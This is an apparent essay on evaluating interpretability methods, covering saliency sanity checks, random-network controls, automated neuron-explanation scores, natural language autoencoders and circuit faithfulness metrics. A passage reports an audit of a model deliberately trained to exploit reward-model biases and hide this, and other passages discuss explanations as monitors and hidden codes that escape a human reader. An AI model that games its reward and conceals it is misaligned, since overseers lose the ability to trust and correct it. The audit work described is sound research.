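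Nearly everyone in the debate wants a mixture of curiosity-driven and pragmatic work, and they disagree about which the next researcher should do. Casper said in 2023 that most safety-minded interpretability was basic science. In 2025 the DeepMind team still thought curiosity-driven work was over-represented, but found it hard to say how many people were attempting full reverse-engineering. If pragmatic work has since become the norm, the same argument would be a reason for the next researcher to do curiosity-driven work.

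## Controlled tests of explanations that no task had checked

Defenders of task metrics predict that explanations which never faced an outside test will often be wrong. Some of the best evidence on this comes from experiments in which researchers already knew the right answer or had made sure there was nothing to find. Three of these experiments, from 2017 to 2021, studied image classifiers, a chip from early home computers, and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The models have changed since, but researchers still draw conclusions from the same kinds of evidence.

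### Networks that had learned nothing

Marks used saliency maps as his example of an illusory insight. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the score for "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. Other kinds adjust this calculation to get clearer pictures, such as Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several saliency methods in two ways. First, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, from the output layer down, and compared the new maps with the originals. Second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and made maps of that network. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

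The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer, changed when the team randomised the network's layers. Guided Backpropagation gave the same maps however much of the network the team randomised. Its maps did change when the labels were shuffled, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training data. Two other methods had mixed results. People judging their maps by eye would have missed the problem, because the bird was still visible after the team had randomised many layers. But a correlation with the original maps that took account of whether each pixel counted for or against "bird" fell to zero almost immediately.

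*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation tests depends on the data. Its experiments included images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these images Guided Backpropagation passed, as plain gradients did, because its maps picked out the relevant object and looked different from the maps of a random network. So Guided Backpropagation's failures in 2018 show that a map can look convincing for the wrong reasons, but they don't show that the method never works.

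Méloux and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan contains so many spots that some will seem to respond by chance if researchers test each one separately without correcting for the number of tests.

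Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT with random weights and found activations that correlated, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether a sentence was positive. They expect a standard correction for multiple tests to remove these correlations, as it did for the salmon. The harder cases are probes that easily beat chance but do no better than probes trained on a random network.

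To find such cases, they run the same method on the trained model and on B random copies of it, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, a trained model that beats all of them gets 1/101, or about 0.01. If eight copies match or beat it, p is 9/101, or about 0.09, and the finding fails the usual threshold. They tried this on three kinds of probe:

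- Sentiment in film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but on no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random copies. The later layers showed a clear upward trend.
- Parts of speech. Only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- The latitude and longitude of places, from their names, in a small model called Pythia. The model's first representation of the names already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing it through random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly, and by the last layers the trained model was far ahead of the random ones.

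Random networks do this well because they scramble their input without destroying the information in it. "Awful" and "superb" still get different vectors, and a probe trained on labels can learn to tell them apart. The trained BERT may well represent sentiment, but a probe that beats guessing is weak evidence that training produced that representation. Other researchers have also found apparently interpretable SAE latents in random transformers. The result for places is useful because it shows that a real finding can pass the test.

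### A chip with a known design and a neuron with three meanings

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a system that engineers understand completely, in contrast to a random network, which has nothing to explain. The system was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it in software. Jonas and Kording treated three video games as the chip's behaviours and studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience.

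First they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were needed by only one game, so a neuroscientist might conclude that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is specialized for that game. But the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game.

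The other methods failed in similar ways. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A method for inferring which parts of the chip influence which others found some real connections and missed others. Another method compressed the activity of all the transistors into a few signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but knowing they exist does little to explain how the chip processes information.

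Most of the measurements were accurate, but a researcher would naturally misinterpret them. A downstream task would not necessarily have corrected the mistake. If the task were to disable Donkey Kong and leave Space Invaders running, a researcher could succeed perfectly by removing the "Donkey Kong transistor" without knowing what it does. A prediction about a fourth game would be a better test, and Jonas and Kording thought the finding was unlikely to carry over to other games.

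The comparison is limited because these were tools for studying brains and the chip was not trained like a neural network. Jonas and Kording also simulated only the start of each game, and thought that removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Still, removing transistors is a form of ablation, which interpretability researchers use routinely.

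Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined another common practice, inferring what a unit means from the texts that activate it most. They first looked at unit 221 in BERT's last layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone using only one of these sources would have had a clear and apparently well-supported explanation of the unit.

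To see how common this was, the team showed two annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether they shared a pattern. Some sets contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen unit, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activation space, and some contained random sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set was random.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
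|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Units did no better than random directions, so their 80% against 14% for random sentences is not evidence that units stand for concepts, though it would have looked strong by itself. Each unit also had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four datasets.

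Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the top ten sentences from a new dataset share a different theme. They did find evidence that some directions keep one meaning throughout the space. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which takes little effort.

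### Hypotheses that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already used saliency maps and single neurons as case studies of what goes wrong when researchers trust their intuition. They thought that attractive pictures made the problem worse, because a picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They wanted researchers to use intuition as a starting point and then state a hypothesis that an experiment could show to be false. Their example concerns neurons that respond selectively to some feature, such as curves, and it improves in four steps:

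- Very weak: selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody can say what result would count against this.
- Weak: if selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. This could be false, but finding a few such neurons doesn't show that the network depends on them.
- Average: if a network needs selective neurons for its accuracy, removing them should make it less accurate.
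- Strong: removing a curve neuron should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neuron is. But if the network relies more on curves spread across many neurons, removing that combined direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The strong version of a controlled test includes a rival explanation and identifies the result that would favour it. Many popular claims about neurons had never been tested this way. In 2017, for example, researchers trained a network to predict text and found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a passage was positive. Leavitt and Morcos cite later work in which removing the neuron barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. In their own experiments, they penalised networks during training for having neurons selective for one class of image. Such neurons were largely unnecessary, and the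 networks sometimes performed better without them.

Judging explanations by their predictions is useful even though we can already predict perfectly what a network will do by running it, because the predictions test the explanation. In Leavitt and Morcos's example, a researcher who has correctly identified the curve neurons should be able to say beforehand what the network will do without them, and running the altered network will show if the prediction is wrong.

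Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) build on this demand in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, making falsifiability part of the definition of the field. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also builds on it, applying the 2020 standard to work that intervenes on a network's internals and rating the hypotheses in that work as weakly to moderately falsifiable. That is an improvement, but the paper also argues that a properly falsifiable claim needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success, which current methods have trouble providing.

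### Scoreboards and planted answers

In 2025 one researcher argued that interpretability's trouble comes from copying the habits of the rest of machine learning. People who build more capable models can use loose statistics because public benchmarks, such as the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, soon expose bad ideas. Interpretability has no benchmark for whether researchers understand a network's internals, so those who use loose statistics can fool themselves for years and leave others to debunk their results. The researcher concluded that they must design their own safeguards, and should ask how each result might mislead them and what test would reveal this. Marks noticed the same lack of a benchmark but concluded that the field should build one.

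A member of the team behind the InterpBench benchmark replied that researchers could test their methods on networks whose algorithm they know, as Jonas and Kording had recommended. The first researcher liked the idea but pointed out that people don't know whether a network trained in the ordinary way learned the algorithm they expected, and that a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may no longer resemble the ones they care about.

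Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* to test methods that search for circuits automatically. The tool Tracr can compile a short program into a transformer with a known circuit, but most of the resulting weights and activations are zero. So the team used most of the compiled models as templates and trained more ordinary networks to follow them.

The training runs the template on one input but replaces one intermediate value with the value from another input, makes the matching swap of activations in the new network, and penalises the network if the two outputs differ. A network trained only this way could get the right answers while doing part of the calculation in components that are supposed to be idle. The team therefore also swapped activations in the idle components and penalised any change in the output. This produced 86 small networks with circuits that the team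 had chosen, including a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2.

On 16 of the InterpBench networks, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, was clearly better than subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients (p ≈ 0.0004). The two methods had looked about equally good in earlier comparisons, but researchers had scored them largely against circuits that people had found by hand and that might have been wrong.

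Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until both kinds of swap gave perfect results. They suggest that this could explain why two of the gradient-based methods did badly. If so, the ranking depends partly on how the team planted the circuits and might change on an ordinary network. The planted circuits may also not be entirely accurate. When the team set activations to zero instead of swapping or averaging them, components outside the circuit mattered, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

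The networks are still more realistic than Tracr's by several measures. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks, and their accuracy responds more like theirs when ACDC removes components. But each performs only one small algorithm. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on these networks won't work on large ones. The small gradients weaken that argument, because a method could fail on InterpBench for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere. If people competed for the top InterpBench score, they would also have a reason to design methods for networks with tiny gradients, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

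### What caught the errors

The defenders of task metrics are right that interpretability researchers can believe attractive explanations for a long time. Saliency maps were already in use on medical images when their problems came to light. But researchers were able to refute these explanations, mostly with simple controls. Adebayo and colleagues used random weights, Bolukbasi and colleagues used random directions and more datasets, and Jonas and Kording compared their results with the chip's actual design.

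Researchers also tested whether saliency maps were useful to people. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2017 experiment in which the maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about images. In a 2020 study, the maps helped only slightly. Both studies come close to downstream tasks, and the 2017 result came a year before the randomisation tests. The two results supported the suspicion that something was wrong, and the randomisation tests helped to explain what.

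Many downstream tasks would not have revealed the errors. Researchers had also scored saliency maps by how well they located the object in an image, and a method that mostly traces edges might do reasonably well at that without using anything the classifier had learned. A sentiment detector built on a random BERT beats guessing, so it would count as progress on a leaderboard whose baseline was chance. Méloux and colleagues raise this problem as an objection to judging explanations only by their usefulness. They write that a benchmark of useful tasks "can still return dead salmons" if nobody compares the results with those from a random network.

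Marks's rule that interpretability must beat the best simple baseline serves much the same purpose as a control. Adebayo's edge detector was both, because it was a simple way to get similar pictures without looking inside the network. A baseline shows whether somebody could have got the result without interpretability, which matters most to an engineer choosing a tool. Someone who wants to know whether an explanation is true has more need of a control, which shows whether the method would have given the same result with nothing there to find.

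None of these studies shows how often untested explanations are wrong. Researchers usually write about an illusion after finding one, and nobody has drawn a random sample of published explanations and tested them all. Bolukbasi and colleagues come closest, because they chose their units at random, but they studied one layer of one model. Passing a control is also a minimal requirement, as Méloux and colleagues say. A circuit can beat every random network and still be only one of several incompatible circuits that explain the behaviour equally well.

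Researchers also can't use controls to determine which true findings are worth having. Jonas and Kording's analysis did detect the chip's clock, and it would have passed any test against random data. A task can help identify the findings worth having if someone chose it because the answer matters.

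## Explanation scores as optimization targets

The annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment read ten sentences at a time, which is far too slow for an SAE with millions of latents. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write explanations and check them. The checking gives every explanation an internal score, and once scores are easy to compute, people can select for them or train on them. These scores are therefore a test of whether internal scores avoid the Goodhart problems that critics see in task metrics.

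### How a language model writes and scores an explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model from the same company. A neuron is a single unit of the network itself, not of an SAE. The method works like this:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and save the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly.
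2. Show these excerpts, with the activation of each token, to an explainer model, and ask for a short description such as "years between 2000 and 2003".
3. Give the description to a simulator, another language model, together with new excerpts. Ask how strongly, from 0 to 10, the neuron should activate on each token.

The simulator assigns a probability P(k) to each number k, and the predicted activation of token t is the average

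sₜ = 0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + … + 10·P(10).

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions sₜ and the real activations aₜ:

r = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √(Σ(sₜ − s̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)²),

where s̄ and ā are averages over all the tokens. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if they are no help.

Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed cheaper scores. An SAE latent is zero almost everywhere, so they reasoned that an explanation mainly has to separate texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. In detection, a judge model uses the explanation to pick out whole texts that activate the latent. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the judge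 decides whether they are the tokens on which the latent activates. On a test with equal numbers of activating and other texts, the judge's accuracy is

score = ½ × (share of activating texts picked + share of other texts rejected).

Some researchers instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that the judge rates a random activating text above a random non-activating one. Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million latents costs about $200.

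### A high score with mostly wrong picks

Suppose a latent activates on 1% of texts, and a judge who has read its explanation is right 90% of the time, both on texts that activate the latent and on texts that don't. Its balanced score is 0.90, which looks good. In 10,000 ordinary texts, 100 activate the latent and the judge picks 90 of them. It also wrongly picks 990 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 1,080 picks are correct, or about 8%. In general,

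precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F),

where p is the share of texts that activate the latent, R is the share of those that the judge picks, and F is the share of other texts that it picks by mistake. Here this gives 0.009 / 0.108. Paulo and colleagues note that activating texts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts for an SAE latent. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand of the same judge's picks would be correct.

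The balanced score also barely registers improvements in precision, as four explanations of the 1% latent show:

| Activating texts picked (R) | Other texts picked (F) | Balanced score | Correct picks on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.900 | 8% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.945 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.9495 | 90% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.950 | 9% |

Nine in ten of the last explanation's picks are wrong, yet it scores higher than the third. A researcher who writes many explanations and keeps the highest-scoring one will therefore tend to keep a broad one. This is extremal Goodhart, because the score almost stops depending on precision near the top of the scale.

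Typical tests are also too small to detect the difference. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a paper on writing explanations in a structured language, uses 50 activating and 50 random texts in its detection test. An explanation with F = 1% has a 61% chance of getting all 50 random texts right, even though half of its picks on ordinary text would be wrong.

EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' work, gives an example of an overly broad explanation. A latent activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but the explanation says that it activates on "stop". Few random texts contain the word, so few would expose the mistake. A person who wants a rough label may not mind, but someone who uses the explanation to predict when the latent will activate will usually be wrong.

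### Audits of the scores

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons (only 0.6%) whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fitted the explanation, and the team checked whether the neuron activated on those words. They also checked whether strings that did activate the neuron fitted the explanation.

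Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50, and the F1 score, which combines them, 0.56. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Pairing explanations with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so the explanations did contain information. But the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, since every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a relationship harder to detect.

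Huang and colleagues also showed how a poor explanation can get a perfect simulation score. Each test used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron activates only on "2000" and its explanation is "2000 and 2001", half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but the test will almost never include "2001". Choosing the top 0.6% of neurons by this score therefore favours neurons whose ten excerpts happened to miss the errors in their explanations, which is regressional Goodhart.

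In a second, causal test, the team swapped the value of a supposed "years" neuron between prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which should have changed the answer if the neuron represented the year. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested played the roles their explanations described. A single neuron may have too little effect to change an answer even if its label is right, and Huang and colleagues doubt that neurons are the best unit to study. Still, an explanation can predict activations without describing anything the model uses, and neither simulation nor detection would reveal this.

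*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) puts 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework and applies two sanity checks to their metrics. The checks corrupt the labels that mark which inputs match the explanation, one by removing correct labels and the other by adding wrong ones. A sound metric's score should drop in both cases. Many common metrics failed at least one check, including AUC, the difference in average activation, and recall by itself. Recall is computed only on inputs that activate the unit, so adding wrong labels to other inputs can never lower it. Scoring on a mixture of top and random excerpts, as Bills and colleagues did, also failed. Paulo and colleagues describe this mixture as standard practice, adopted because it makes a small test less noisy.

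Even a correct explanation may reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies with random weights, and on a control in which the trained model received random noise in place of its input tokens. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote and judged explanations for 100 latents sampled from each SAE.

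For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores were also similar. The gap was wider for the smallest models. However, latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas latents in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

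So the explanations of the random networks may well have been accurate. A latent that activates on a single word is easy to describe, and random networks represent different words distinctly, as the probes on random copies of BERT showed. Fuzzing measures how easy a latent is to describe, which depends partly on the structure of text. A team could raise the score by changing its SAEs to produce more single-word latents, without learning anything more about the network, which would be causal Goodhart. Heap and colleagues recommend keeping the scores as "useful but insufficient proxies" and always including a random network for comparison.

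The scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly while changing the source of the texts, the random draw of excerpts, the explainer model, or the wording of the explanation. They calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. In the notation of the earlier calculation, this share is 1/(1 + v), where v is the noise variance.

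When the team drew new excerpts from the same source, the share for detection scores on a Pythia model was 0.18, so v was about 4.6 and 82% of a latent's lead was luck. The share for simulation scores was about zero. For both scores, the top ten latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording an explanation had little effect on either score, but fuzzing scores were unreliable under every change.

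This is regressional Goodhart with a very noisy metric, and it is easy to reduce. If the errors are independent, averaging ten draws would reduce v to about 0.46 and raise the surviving share of a lead to 68%. The noise also makes adversarial Goodhart easier, because a team can try several text sources and explainer models and report the combination that favours its own SAE. The audit contains no evidence that anyone has done this. It found that the type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any score, less than the testing choices did. The three types may have been about equally interpretable, but someone comparing two published scores couldn't tell whether they were.

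An SAE's interpretability score only weakly predicts how useful it is for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks a pool of SAEs by an interpretability score and by how well their latents steer a model. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of about 0.30, which means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest for very sparse SAEs, and it weakened and sometimes reversed as more latents were active at once. A team that relied on the link outside the range where it holds would run into extremal Goodhart.

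Paulo and colleagues suggest one reason for the weak link. They found a latent that makes the model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple pattern in the texts that activate it. Its detection score was only 0.6, so anyone keeping the latents with the highest detection scores would discard it. They therefore added an intervention score:

S = average over prompts of [log P(explanation | steered text) − log P(explanation | ordinary text)].

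One explanation score measures how much more likely a judge finds the explanation after reading text the model wrote with the latent switched on. Strong steering can produce a very obvious effect with almost any latent, so scores are compared only at equal steering strength.

### Explainers trained on simulation scores

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, used the simulation score to train a new explainer. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) aimed to describe all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each of 2,000 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions, and the team kept the one with the highest simulation score. They trained the explainer to produce the selected descriptions, then had it write 25 per neuron and again kept the highest-scoring one.

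Selection clearly helps in some cases by filtering out bad descriptions without a person having to read them. For one neuron, four of five candidate descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". The fifth, that the neuron responded to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

To keep the compute needed for simulation manageable, the team also trained the simulator, first on random descriptions from the explainer and then on the descriptions that the first version of the simulator ranked highest. The explainer and simulator therefore learned from each other's outputs. Choi and colleagues warn that such a simulator can pick up patterns that people can't interpret, and give higher scores to descriptions that are less useful to a human reader. This would be causal Goodhart, because the score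 would rise without the descriptions becoming clearer.

They checked for this on 100 random neurons. A human expert, who could revise each description to improve its score, averaged 0.55 against the explainer's 0.61. The explainer still led, 0.38 to 0.34, when the simulator was a larger Llama model not trained for that role. So at least part of the gain came from better descriptions rather than habits the explainer and simulator shared. Picking the best of 25 inflated the score only a little, since scores on fresh excerpts differed by 0.04 on average.

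These checks still used mostly excerpts with very strong activations, so they couldn't show whether the descriptions were too broad. Early users of Transluce's tools needed that information because steering a model requires knowing about related contexts in which a neuron does not activate. Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a score based on precision.

### Natural language autoencoders

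Anthropic went further by training the explainer on reconstruction, with no labels and no judge. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a text of a few paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the text and outputs a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two vectors. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which texts that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. The team reports the fraction of variance explained,

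FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while FVE kept rising, which is an example of extremal Goodhart. The team responded by adding constraints that don't come from the score. Both copies first train on summaries that Claude wrote of the original passages, and during reinforcement learning a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this starting point. FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of reinforcement learning.

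The explanations also became more informative on five tests in which the team knew something the activation should contain, though some gains were small, such as a rise in classification accuracy from 83% to 86%. The team notes that a language model reading the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests can track progress during training but don't show that the method is better than others.

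Stronger evidence comes from automated audits of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the reward model that graded it, and to hide this. AI agents using the autoencoder found the root cause of the behavior even without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible, and SAEs did not reliably help. The explanations also helped diagnose an unplanned problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

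Many individual statements in the explanations are false. The verbalizer may invent a quotation or name a king whom the input never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined. The team warns that an explanation may describe structure absent from the activation, because the verbalizer is a full language model and can draw its own inferences. A probe or an SAE applies a simple operation, so it is less able to invent content. The team can check claims about the input against the input, but it has no such check for claims about what the model is thinking.

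Later studies found that more training can make the claims worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models. An index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). By the end of training, about 80% of the claims had no support in the source text. A 2026 post, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, reports that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning of an autoencoder for a Qwen model.

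The same post describes a more extreme test, in which Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the first stage of training. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, reached 0.67.

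Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify an activation without describing it, much as a shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. In an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a model used an explanation to pick the right activation out of 40. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original explanations and 94.9% of the time after the experimenters made one claim false. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the true activation. A false claim therefore has a very small effect on the reconstruction compared with the existing error.

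In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses real dependence. Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the two networks developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor used to recover the activation. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of these codes but still relied on the true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French, and found little sign of them. The codes may be less common in large models, or the paraphrase test may miss some of them.

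The false claims and the codes are both examples of causal Goodhart. The verbalizer can raise the score by quoting the last word or by using a code, but neither makes the rest of the explanation more accurate.

Still, training on the score also improved explanations in some respects. Lek and colleagues gave a judge either the right explanation or the explanation of a closely related text, for example one in which Bob lends Alice a book instead of the reverse. After the first stage of training, the judge typically gave the correct answer 2 to 3 times as much probability with the right explanation as with the wrong one. A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning raised this to between 3 and 11 times. The work on false summaries also included a test in which Claude added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every normal summary. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, since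 it used up space without helping reconstruction.

There is also some evidence that a model trained to explain activations does more than guess from the topic. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain its own computations does so better than other models can, even more capable ones. That model was trained with correct answers as labels, as are activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations.

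Researchers can also improve the score. Lek and colleagues point out that ordinary reconstruction does not reward information that rules out some activations but leaves the average of the rest unchanged. When they switched to a score that rewards it, the explanations kept most of their gains in usefulness and false claims increased less. Gao predicted that researchers would find and fix flaws in internal metrics in this way. But the new score still measures how well a text predicts an activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward unsupported wording.

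Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming hypotheses by other methods. The autoencoder can then help even if most of its detailed claims are false, because an investigator can check and drop false leads. The auditing agents worked this way, so their success shows that the explanations contained good leads. It is much weaker evidence that the explanations are reliable enough for an automatic monitor that acts on each one without checking it.

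## Faithfulness scores as targets in circuit discovery

A circuit describes how multiple units work together, whereas a written explanation describes one unit at a time. Researchers score a circuit by its faithfulness to the full model. At first they found circuits by hand and calculated the score at the end. Since 2023 they have often used algorithms to search for circuits, and some of these optimize the circuit for the score.

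### How the search works

The most studied circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In 2022 a team found this circuit in GPT-2 Small by hand. It contained more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

An algorithm needs the same prompts, corrupted versions of them with other names, and a graph of the network. The nodes of the graph are attention heads and blocks of neurons. An edge is a connection through which a later node reads what an earlier node wrote. The search has four steps:

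1. Score every edge for its importance on the prompts.
2. Keep the edges with the highest scores, up to a chosen size.
3. Ablate all the others, usually by giving them the values they have on the corrupted prompts.
4. Measure how much of the model's behaviour survives.

Methods differ mainly in how they score the edges. ACDC, from 2023, starts at the network's output and works back towards the input. It ablates one edge at a time and drops the edge if the output barely changes. This is slow, because every test needs another run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

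effect of an edge ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a,

where a is the activation on the ordinary prompt, a′ is the activation on the corrupted one, and m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, which is often false, so later versions use integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over several points between a and a′.

Other methods learn a mask. Subnetwork probing, for example, attaches a switch to every node and trains the switches by gradient descent to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's. ACDC and attribution patching evaluate edges one by one, but a learned mask optimises the score of the whole circuit, or something very close to it. On models trained for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025), learned masks found much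 smaller circuits than attribution did at every level of accuracy.

### The formula

Researchers usually measure the model's preference m by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A common form of faithfulness is then

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty),

where "full" is m for the intact model, "circuit" is m when only the circuit is left, and "empty" is m when everything is ablated. The score is 0 for a circuit that does no better than nothing and 1 for a circuit that matches the model. Three made-up cases show how it behaves:

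| Case | Full | Empty | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A circuit under a mild ablation | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 / 2.5 = 0.88 |
| The same circuit under a harsher ablation | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.50 |
| A circuit without the opposing components, mild ablation | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 / 2.5 = 1.24 |

The circuit in the second row has exactly the same edges as the one in the first. It scores lower because the harsher ablation deletes information that was still available to the circuit under the mild one.

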